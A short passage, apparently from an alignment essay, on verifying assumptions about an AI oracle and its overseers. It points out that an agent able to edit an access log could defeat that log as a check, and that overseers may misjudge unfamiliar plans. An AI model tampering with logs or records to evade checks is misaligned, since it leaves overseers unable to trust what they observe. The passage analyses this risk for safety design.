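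The second response is stronger for equipment that the designers build themselves, but a check is also an observation. If an engineer uses an access log to confirm that nobody read an answer, and the oracle can edit that log, the log is no better than the camera in the vault. The check has to take place before the agent can interfere, or rely on something the agent cannot alter.

The first response is stronger when the assumptions are about people. An overseer who has judged many familiar plans correctly may still be wrong about an unfamiliar one, and the designers can't test the overseer on plans that nobody yet understands. The likelihood in direct learning is even harder to check, because no data can confirm it without another assumption about what the user wants.
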